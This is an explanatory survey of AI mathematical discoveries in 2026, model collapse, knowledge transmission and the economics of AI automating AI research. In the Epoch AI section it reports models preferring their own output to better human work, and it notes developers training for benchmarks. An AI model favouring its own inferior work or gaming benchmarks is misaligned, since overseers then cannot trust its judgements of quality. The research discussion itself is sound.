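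On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check. Rubinstein had also begun writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still reduced the central estimate to thirteen claims that it did not prove.

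### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and many rules. Each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other, as in "y is 3 more than x". If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy. A solver picks a value for one variable, follows the rules to find the rest, and tries another value if a contradiction appears. The puzzle is much harder if even a few rules have to be broken, because the solver doesn't know which ones.

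In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is then hard even to estimate roughly how much of the puzzle can be solved. For example, if each variable has enough possible values, it should be NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical optimization problems it is also NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give.

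OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026, among hundreds of results from an internal model. Like earlier work on the problem, it translates a problem known to be NP-hard into a unique game. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, separates the proof's new parts from the old. The old parts include several classic theorems about such translations and a more recent theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, which the proof uses unchanged.

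The main new part is a code for writing the values of the variables. Such a translation needs a test that detects false solutions by checking only a few places. In this test, small random changes almost never alter the value that a correct encoding represents, so a solvable puzzle still passes nearly all the time. Other assignments can pass often only if they have a simple structure, and Khot, Minzer and Safra's theorem already covers those. The new code therefore let the model apply an existing theorem where nobody had managed to before.

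Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, called it a "completely new bizarre code", as quoted by her husband Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She said it was neither of the codes the field normally used, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) reports that Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, later asked Claude for a better-written version and got one.

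People contributed the conjecture and the theorems, but apparently little to the search. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results in the release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI did not say this about this proof specifically.

Human researchers were also getting closer. Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years, and earlier in 2026 he and two doctoral students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours on 11 September that OpenAI already had a proof of the full conjecture. The three posted their 95-page paper three days later. If the rumours were accurate, OpenAI's model found its proof without seeing theirs.

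The Lean version of OpenAI's proof has 475 files and covers the full statement. It also proves the older theorems from scratch, so it doesn't depend on earlier papers having stated them correctly. Gasarch worries that whoever writes a theorem in Lean may write something slightly different from what mathematicians meant. The Riemann proof largely avoided this problem because its statement was already in a public library. For a newly written statement, people still have to read the definitions, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

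Some of the other October results had no Lean proof, which gives an idea of how useful the checker is. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and corrected 14 others. This is a low rate for such a large release, but it counts only the mistakes that people found in a day.

### Why mathematics still needed the human record

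The proofs of 2026 relied heavily on human theorems, although Lean is as strict about proofs as the rules of Go are about games, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human material. One reason is that a program starting from scratch can learn almost nothing from a proof checker. A game of Go produces a winner to learn from even when the moves are random, but random text is practically never a proof. If a proof has 100 steps and a program chooses each at random from 1,000 possibilities, its chance of success is 1 in 10³⁰⁰, and every failure looks the same. Pretraining makes early success likely enough for the loop of generating and checking to start.

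A program could in principle begin with trivial theorems and work upward, but truth is a weaker guide in mathematics than winning is in Go. The program could prove endless true statements about sums of large numbers without getting closer to the zeta function. Human writing records which definitions people have found useful and which questions they thought were worth asking, and Lean can't test for either.

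The year's other results varied in how much they relied on old ideas. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, using known tools where nobody had applied them before. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new", OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In September another OpenAI model showed that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The October release included a way to multiply large matrices in about n^2.25 steps, using a completely different approach from the one that set the old record of about n^2.37. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, two important classes of algebraic computation, are different, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my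 kitchen*.

These results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because nobody seems to have tested the pretrained models alone on the same problems. But the Unique Games proof resembles what the experiments with made-up skills would lead us to expect. It combines several inherited theorems, and the model built something new to connect them where they didn't fit together.

### Fields without a checker

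Byrnes lists moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law and running a business as fields that have no equivalent of Lean. Williams says the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so AI could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI.

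David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people know, and that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

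For other fields, Silver and Sutton propose using measurements of the world as the score. A system that helps someone get fit could learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and one that teaches languages could learn from exam results. They think such scores are better than people's ratings of a system's suggestions, because raters can't reward a good idea they don't recognize. In Go, a human judge might well have marked down some of AlphaGo Zero's best moves.

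Such measurements are often only proxies for what people want. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter, so a system that learned only from heart rate might recommend them. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count and how much. That could catch many mistakes, but it makes human judgement the final check again, with the limits they wanted to escape. Real-world results are also noisy and slow. A shop's sales depend on the weather as well as its prices, so a pricing system would need data from many shops or many months to learn how well its prices work, whereas a single game of Go ends with a definite winner.

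Another possibility is that skills learned with a checker carry over to problems without one. Byrnes notes that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason this way, also improved on new scientific problems that it had no checker for, but it reportedly became slightly worse at poetry.

A model can also judge the answers, as in GIANTS and Co-Scientist. The judge used to train GIANTS compared answers with the real idea, which isn't available for a discovery nobody has made yet. Co-Scientist judged its hypotheses without such a reference, and human experts only slightly preferred its output to that of ordinary models.

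Byrnes sees some truth in the cynical view that human discernment isn't worth much either, but he thinks it goes much too far. The cynic's evidence is that the fields without a checker are the ones that have made no real progress in fifty years. Mathematics is the best counterexample, because people built nearly all of it before proof checkers existed. But mathematicians could look for gaps in each other's arguments, and it is much easier to agree on a gap in a proof than in a theory of inflation. AI will probably pass human experts more slowly in economics or law than it did in mathematics, even if its discernment becomes as good as theirs.

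## How AI discoveries are kept and passed on

Human culture grows because discoveries outlive the people who make them. Likewise, an AI's discovery adds to shared knowledge only if it outlasts the run that produced it. Developers can preserve discoveries in several ways, which differ in how long they take, what they lose and who decides what to keep.

### From a single run to a new model

A language model works within a context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes its own reasoning, so it can immediately use anything it works out during a run. If the window fills up, the surrounding software usually has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, so the model chooses what to keep. When the run ends, anything unsaved is lost. Anthropic's search for enzyme systems used about 950 agents for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours, which is about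 ten working years for one person. A person who had spent ten years on the search would also remember what had failed and why.

Agents can share findings within seconds by writing notes in files that other agents read. These files can be copied exactly, but they leave out anything the agent didn't write down, and they spread mistakes as fast as discoveries.

Publishing a paper or code takes longer, often weeks, but makes a finding available to everyone. The company decides what to release. If the rumours about the Unique Games Conjecture were accurate, OpenAI had its proof at least 25 days before publishing it. Papers by AI systems can omit failed attempts, as human papers do. Lean proofs lose less of what later work needs, because another program can use a proved theorem as a step in its own proof even if nobody has understood how the theorem was proved.

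A finding usually takes months to get into the parameters of a new model, and it must first pass the developer's filters. The model may still not learn it, because a discovery described in a single paper is about as obscure as the facts that leading models usually get wrong. The model is much more likely to learn it if other people write about it, or if the developer generates many versions of it for training.

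Training on an older model's output can also pass on traits that nobody chose. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on this data also came to prefer owls, but only when both models had started as copies of the same model.

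Even a model with a trillion parameters can be copied exactly in under half an hour. People have no comparable way to pass on what they know. But the copy contains only what the model learned in training, so the newest findings still have to be passed on through summaries, notes and papers, much as human findings are.

### Learning after deployment

A model that kept learning while people used it would not lose its discoveries between conversations, but leading models generally still have fixed parameters after release. Many products save notes from earlier conversations and put the relevant ones into the context window, so Kulveit's observation that a model retained nothing between conversations is partly out of date. However, notes take up space in the window, and a written description of a skill may be a poor substitute for training in it.

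The main technical obstacle to updating a model continually is catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes parameters that older abilities depend on, so the model gets worse at what it could already do. Xie and Hu list three kinds of remedy: mixing in examples from earlier tasks, penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most, and adding new parameters for new tasks. Developers also have a practical reason to update models in batches, since they would have to repeat their safety tests every day on a model that changed daily.

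Simpler artificial learners have accumulated skills over generations. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), agents trained by reinforcement learning could learn from the previous generation as well as from their own attempts. They outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This worked when the training balanced copying with independent learning, presumably because an agent that only copies has nothing new to pass on.

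### Model collapse

Copying can also destroy knowledge. Models can decline when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 pages about pumps includes one page on an unusual fault. A model trained on the collection writes 1,000 new pages, and the next model trains only on those. Even if every model learns exactly how common each fault is, the chance that none of the new pages mentions this one is

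0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

If that happens, later models cannot recover the fault from the pages they have. The table shows the chance that the fault has disappeared from those pages, given the number of original pages that mention it.

| Original pages on the fault | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% |

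Biologists call the same effect genetic drift, and it causes populations to lose most helpful mutations while they are still rare. A new discovery is also easy to lose at first, because only a few pages mention it.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of every passage, trained the next model on those, and repeated this. Later models were worse at predicting real text, and some of their output was text the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

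Real developers don't delete the web each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the old text with adding to it. Their small language models got worse with each generation when new text replaced the old, but not when they kept everything. A simple mathematical model gives the same result. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, it is at most

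1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds about 1.65. After ten generations the error would be ten times as large with replacement and at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. A growing collection that contained only machine-made data would still get worse without limit, though slowly, so keeping the originals matters as well as the amount of data.

A model can lose rare items while its average error stays low. In another of their experiments, on pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved the main differences between people, but details such as glasses no longer seemed to appear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argued that ordinary practice avoids the catastrophic versions, but they considered the loss of rare material a real threat.

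*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measured that loss in the small model that Shumailov and colleagues used. Each of ten generations trained on the previous one's output, mixed with different amounts of fresh human text. Perplexity started at 47.

| Fresh human text | Final perplexity | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

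With fresh text the decline levelled off, but even the half-human mixture ended up with fewer rare words than the original.

Researchers still disagree about how harmful small amounts of machine-made text are. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse persists even when only a small fraction of the data is machine-made, though its mathematical results apply in the limit of very large models and datasets. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They found no collapse from web pages that a model had rewritten, but some signs of it from textbooks that a model had invented, probably because a rewritten page starts from something a person wrote, while an invented textbook can contain only what the model had already learned. They tested only one generation, so smaller losses could still build up over several.

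Developers can therefore avoid collapse if they have kept the original text and can recognize machine-made text. Recognizing it is getting harder. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies require control of the training loop, knowledge of which model wrote the text, or labels. Someone collecting new web pages often has none of these. Old collections remain safe, but new human discoveries arrive mixed with much machine writing. Even a model that isn't retrained can be affected. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that models' responses collapse when they look up documents they wrote themselves.

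The pump example also leaves out selection. A model can learn something new from output that has passed a good test, as AlphaGo Zero did from games against itself, so the danger is greatest in fields without such a test.

### Inherited biases

A culture can also preserve its knowledge and still stop improving. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, had 1,250 people draw arrowheads on a screen, in chains of ten. Each person saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and redrew it from memory. One group of 250 did only this, and the researchers averaged their drawings to estimate what shape people found natural, which was about 103 pixels wide and 108 long.

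The other 1,000 people also tested their arrowheads in a virtual hunt. Each tried four variations and then passed a final design down the chain. The game had four versions, which differed only in which arrowhead worked best. People averaged 950 points out of 1,000 when the best design was 115 pixels wide and long, close to the natural shape, but only 856 when it was 75 by 75.

More generations would probably not have helped, because scores stopped rising after the third. In the researchers' model, a chain settles at

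natural shape + β × (best shape − natural shape),

where β is between 0 and 1. It was about a third in the experiment, so when the best width was 75 pixels, the formula predicts that a chain would settle at about 94. People improved the design a little, but the next person's memory pulled it back toward the familiar shape by about as much.

β rises to 1 as copying errors fall to zero. A chain that copied perfectly would reach the best design however strong people's preferences were. AI agents that pass on exact files should therefore avoid this particular trap. The experiment was a simple case, though, since any small change in the right direction raised the score and each person inherited only one design. In harder problems a designer must choose where to look, and a language model gets much of its sense of what is promising from human writing.

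The history of Go suggests that such blind spots can last a long time. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated only a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move in that match. Although AlphaGo had started from human games, it could depart from human habits once it had a reliable way to test alternatives. Players also learned from its discoveries and went on to develop moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had used.

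Errors in the published record are harder to correct when a model can't run its own tests. A model trained on the published antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues examined would learn that trials of these drugs almost always succeed, although only about half of all the trials did, including unpublished ones. Training it on more papers selected in the same way would only reinforce the error.

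### When people stop adding to the record

AI can also reduce how much people write for one another. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. This decline was relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics sites, where it was less useful. The quality of the remaining posts, as judged by other users, did not noticeably change, so the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

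Many of these questions presumably moved to private conversations with a chatbot. Each answer then helps only the person who asked, and if anyone keeps a record, it is the AI company. Shumailov and colleagues expected data on people's real interactions with AI to become more valuable for this reason.

Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution, explains how useful copying can leave a group no better off. Someone who copies an answer avoids the work of finding it, so copiers do better than everyone else while they are few. As they become more common, fewer people check the facts, and in a changing world the copied answers go out of date. Copiers multiply until they do no better than people who find things out for themselves. Programmers who get every answer from a model could end up in this position when a new programming language appears and nobody has written publicly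 about its faults.

Andrew Peterson modelled a related danger in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). Simulated people could learn from the full range of sources or from an AI that left out unusual ideas. When the AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when it cost the same. The result depends on how much the AI leaves out. Leading models store many rare facts but often fail to recall them, so the simulation probably understates what models contain, though it is closer to what they say. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) concludes that a variety of models reduces the problem.

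### Solved problems and understanding

Some mathematicians worry that AI will add results faster than people can absorb them. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026). It came three days after OpenAI announced its result on the equations of fluid flow (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

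The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists warn in their statement that "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost" unless mathematicians develop these ideas.

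More than 7,000 people had signed within about a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. A community may have to interpret an AI's proof together, as communities have done with human proofs.

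This is a good answer to the complaint that AI proofs are hard to read, and AI can help interpret them, as it did when it shortened the Riemann proof and rewrote the Unique Games one. The medallists' point about training is harder to answer. Mathematicians often assign problems mainly to develop students' skills, and a student who reads a model's solution may miss much of that practice. AI systems could keep building on Lean theorems that no person understands, but fewer people would then be able to judge which results are important or notice when a formal statement differs from what mathematicians meant.

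## How fast new knowledge can be produced

An AI system that has already learned most of what people have written can't gain much more by reading. Any further lead over human designers has to come from a higher r, the amount it adds to the stock of knowledge each year. Economists who study growth usually model that amount as

r = δ × L^λ × K^φ.

L is research effort, for example the number of people doing research, and K is the stock of knowledge. δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ determines how much output grows as researchers are added. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new knowledge. If it is 0.75, they produce about 1.7 times as much, because some repeat each other's work.

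φ determines how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It was 0 for the engineers in the library example, whose yearly additions stayed the same, and 1 in Yudkowsky's wheelbarrow example, where additions grew in proportion to the stock. A negative φ means that discovery slows down as the easy finds run out.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into the number of researchers and research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produces. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but each came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out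 of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, objects to treating steady percentage growth as normal. It counts 25 doublings, which had made chips about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as one in the early 1970s. If 18 times as many researchers can achieve that, each adds well over a million times as much density as a researcher did then. Both descriptions are right, because knowledge of chips made further progress much easier in absolute terms, but not easy enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain the same percentage growth.

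The return on research is the number of times K doubles for each doubling of L when both grow steadily. In the formula, it equals λ/(1 − φ). The number of chip researchers doubled about four times while density doubled about 20 times, so the return was about 5. For technology across the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4, which gives a return of only 0.31. Doubling research effort would then raise the level of technology by about 24%. Part of the difference between the two returns comes from the units, since doubling a chip's density doesn't double its value to the economy.

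### When the researchers are copies of an AI

Human research effort grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every 16 years. An AI company can increase research effort much faster by starting more copies of a model, as long as it has enough computers to run them.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many human researchers' work OpenAI's computing power could match. The colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On AI research tasks, models produce about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count each run as one researcher's working day. At that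 rate, OpenAI could match the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million.

This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that customers use none of the computing power. Actual use inside the company is far lower. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

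Copies may also add less than the same number of people would, because they have the same gaps and tend to try the same ideas. A thousandfold increase in L raises output 178-fold if λ is 0.75, but only 32-fold if λ is 0.5.

Even so, a fast enough increase in research effort (L) can overcome steep diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds that if effective research effort grew fivefold a year for a decade, it would produce more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary pace. Effort would be about 10 million times as large by the end of the decade, while progress over the decade would average about 30 times its usual pace.

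In that calculation L grows at a rate the forecasters chose. Things change if the AI researchers are working on AI, because their discoveries then increase L. Let K stand for how efficiently AI software uses a fixed number of chips. Doubling K allows the company to run twice as many copies, so L rises in proportion to K, and the formula becomes

r = constant × K^(λ + φ).

Each doubling of K takes less time than the one before if λ + φ is more than 1, which is the same as a return on research above 1. If λ + φ is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

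Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ is 1.40 and φ is −0.01, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. They assume that AI has fully automated the research and that the first doubling takes four and a half months. The table compares this with a case where λ is 1.01 and φ is −0.40, which lowers the return from about 1.4 to 0.7.

| Months needed for | Return of 1.4 | Return of 0.7 |
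|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 39 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 151 |

With the higher return, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months. With the lower one, it is less than a tenth as fast after twelve and a half years and still slowing.

The 17-month figure depends heavily on its assumptions. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ and 1 − φ were both half as large, the return would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. The formula also can't hold for long, because it implies an infinite number of doublings within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some problems have to be solved in order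 and that chips can run only so fast.

### Estimates of the feedback loop

Researchers disagree about whether the return for AI software is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
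|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Another Forethought analysis from 2025 gave a range of 1 to 4. Most of the central values in the table are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes a return below 1.

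The historical data may make the return on research effort look too high. AI companies' computing power grew enormously while their software improved, and some of the improvements depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, so the return could also be higher than estimated.

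Tadepalli argues that using a single return obscures an important difference between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips or more people only if both returns are above 1.

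Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, so Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work that only people could do. After adjusting for the contribution of extra computing power, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45.

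In 200,000 simulations that varied these inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result also depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced sustained acceleration, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

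The capability estimate also seems too optimistic, because it assumes that shorter tasks are easier to automate. An experienced scientist may need only ten minutes to notice that an experiment's most interesting result is a side effect, but a model that can write software for days may still miss it.

Computing power for experiments could be another obstacle, and Tadepalli's model leaves it out. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but it might if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Developers already extrapolate from very small models, but nobody has shown that this works for every kind of improvement.

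### Steps that thinking cannot shorten

The same problem arises wherever researchers have to wait for something. Suppose a project takes ten months, and for two of them the researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. If w is the share of the time spent waiting and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. Here w is a fifth.

| Change | Thinking (months) | Waiting (months) | Overall speed-up |
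|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.08 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Infinitely fast thinking, half the experiments | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Most of the gain comes early, and going from 100 times as fast to infinitely fast adds almost nothing. But the last row shows that the limit of 5 isn't fixed, because a better researcher may need fewer experiments.

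Suppose that one of 16 furnace temperatures produces a good alloy, and each test takes a week. Identifying the right temperature by testing in random order takes about eight weeks on average. If each result shows whether the furnace was too hot or too cold, a researcher who always tests near the middle of the remaining range needs at most four weeks. A researcher who knows from the literature that only two temperatures are plausible needs one week. Inherited knowledge can therefore raise the rate of discovery as well as the starting level, and a model that has read the whole literature on alloys may be able to skip many tests.

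Some evidence suggests that AI can choose experiments well. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which models were in some situations better than human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work. The kind of discernment Byrnes describes would reduce the number of experiments needed in any field.

Other experiments measure something nobody can work out in advance. If a new drug harms one patient in 100 in an unexpected way, a trial needs about 300 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A cleverer researcher might predict the harm from the drug's chemistry, but without such a prediction the trial can't be much smaller.

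AI research has its own long waits, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this waiting by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient training can also shorten the wait, although companies have usually used the savings to train larger models.

People inside and outside the AI companies disagree about how much these waits matter. Anthropic claims that AI would have to make its staff about 40 times as productive to double its overall progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough, and says that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eightfold.

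These numbers are little help in predicting what would happen beyond a doubling. Under the waiting formula, Redwood's guess implies that staff spend three eighths of their time waiting, so progress would be only 2.7 times as fast even if the work were infinitely fast. If progress instead rises as a fixed power of the speed of work, the same guess implies that progress would be about seven times as fast if the work were 100 times as fast. Which estimate is closer depends on whether faster thinkers can find ways to avoid the waiting, and data from modest speed-ups can't settle that.

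### Effects on software

Software offers some of the best data on how much of a gain at one step reaches the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

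The gains shrank at each later stage. At the 180% level, developers worked on about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. For agents that work alongside a programmer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

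They attribute this to weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare a release, however fast the coding gets. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At an elasticity of 0, more of one would be useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

To see what 0.25 implies, let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other human work, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two count equally, output is

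(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising C by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Raising it without limit raises output by only 26%. The measured increase in releases is slightly larger, so equal weights can't be quite right, but they show how a large gain in coding can lead to only a small gain in final output.

This limit holds only while people keep doing the other work. An agent that could also review code and prepare releases would remove some of the weak links, which is what Tadepalli means by progress in capability. That model assumed an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. Using 0.25 instead lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.8, which is still above 1. So the weak links in software are a reason to expect slower progress but don't rule out a feedback loop in AI research.

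The lack of growth in app use is weaker evidence about discovery. People have only so many hours for their phones, so a better app may replace an older one without increasing total use. A useful scientific result doesn't have to compete for people's free time.

### Judging what matters

Research also needs judgement that coding data barely measures. Epoch AI tested models for this judgement on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models scored 65% on average. They note that ordinary benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks.

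In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

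That last weakness is serious for a system meant to improve by itself. Running more copies of the same model won't help if they all make the same mistake. In the formula, such errors reduce the useful part of L and probably λ too.

Still, the record is a bad basis for predicting a permanent limit. The best score rose by 17 points in about a month, and in February models had failed every task in a smaller version of the test. The tasks also all come from one organization, Epoch AI, and most of them have no equivalent of the proof checkers used in mathematics, a field in which models found important new ideas in 2026.

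### AI's effect on AI research

AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own research, and they now use models for much of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. They also report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

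The 26% is more informative than the 80%, because writing code is only part of the job. If that 26% took no time and the remaining work went no faster, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since models also help with the remaining work.

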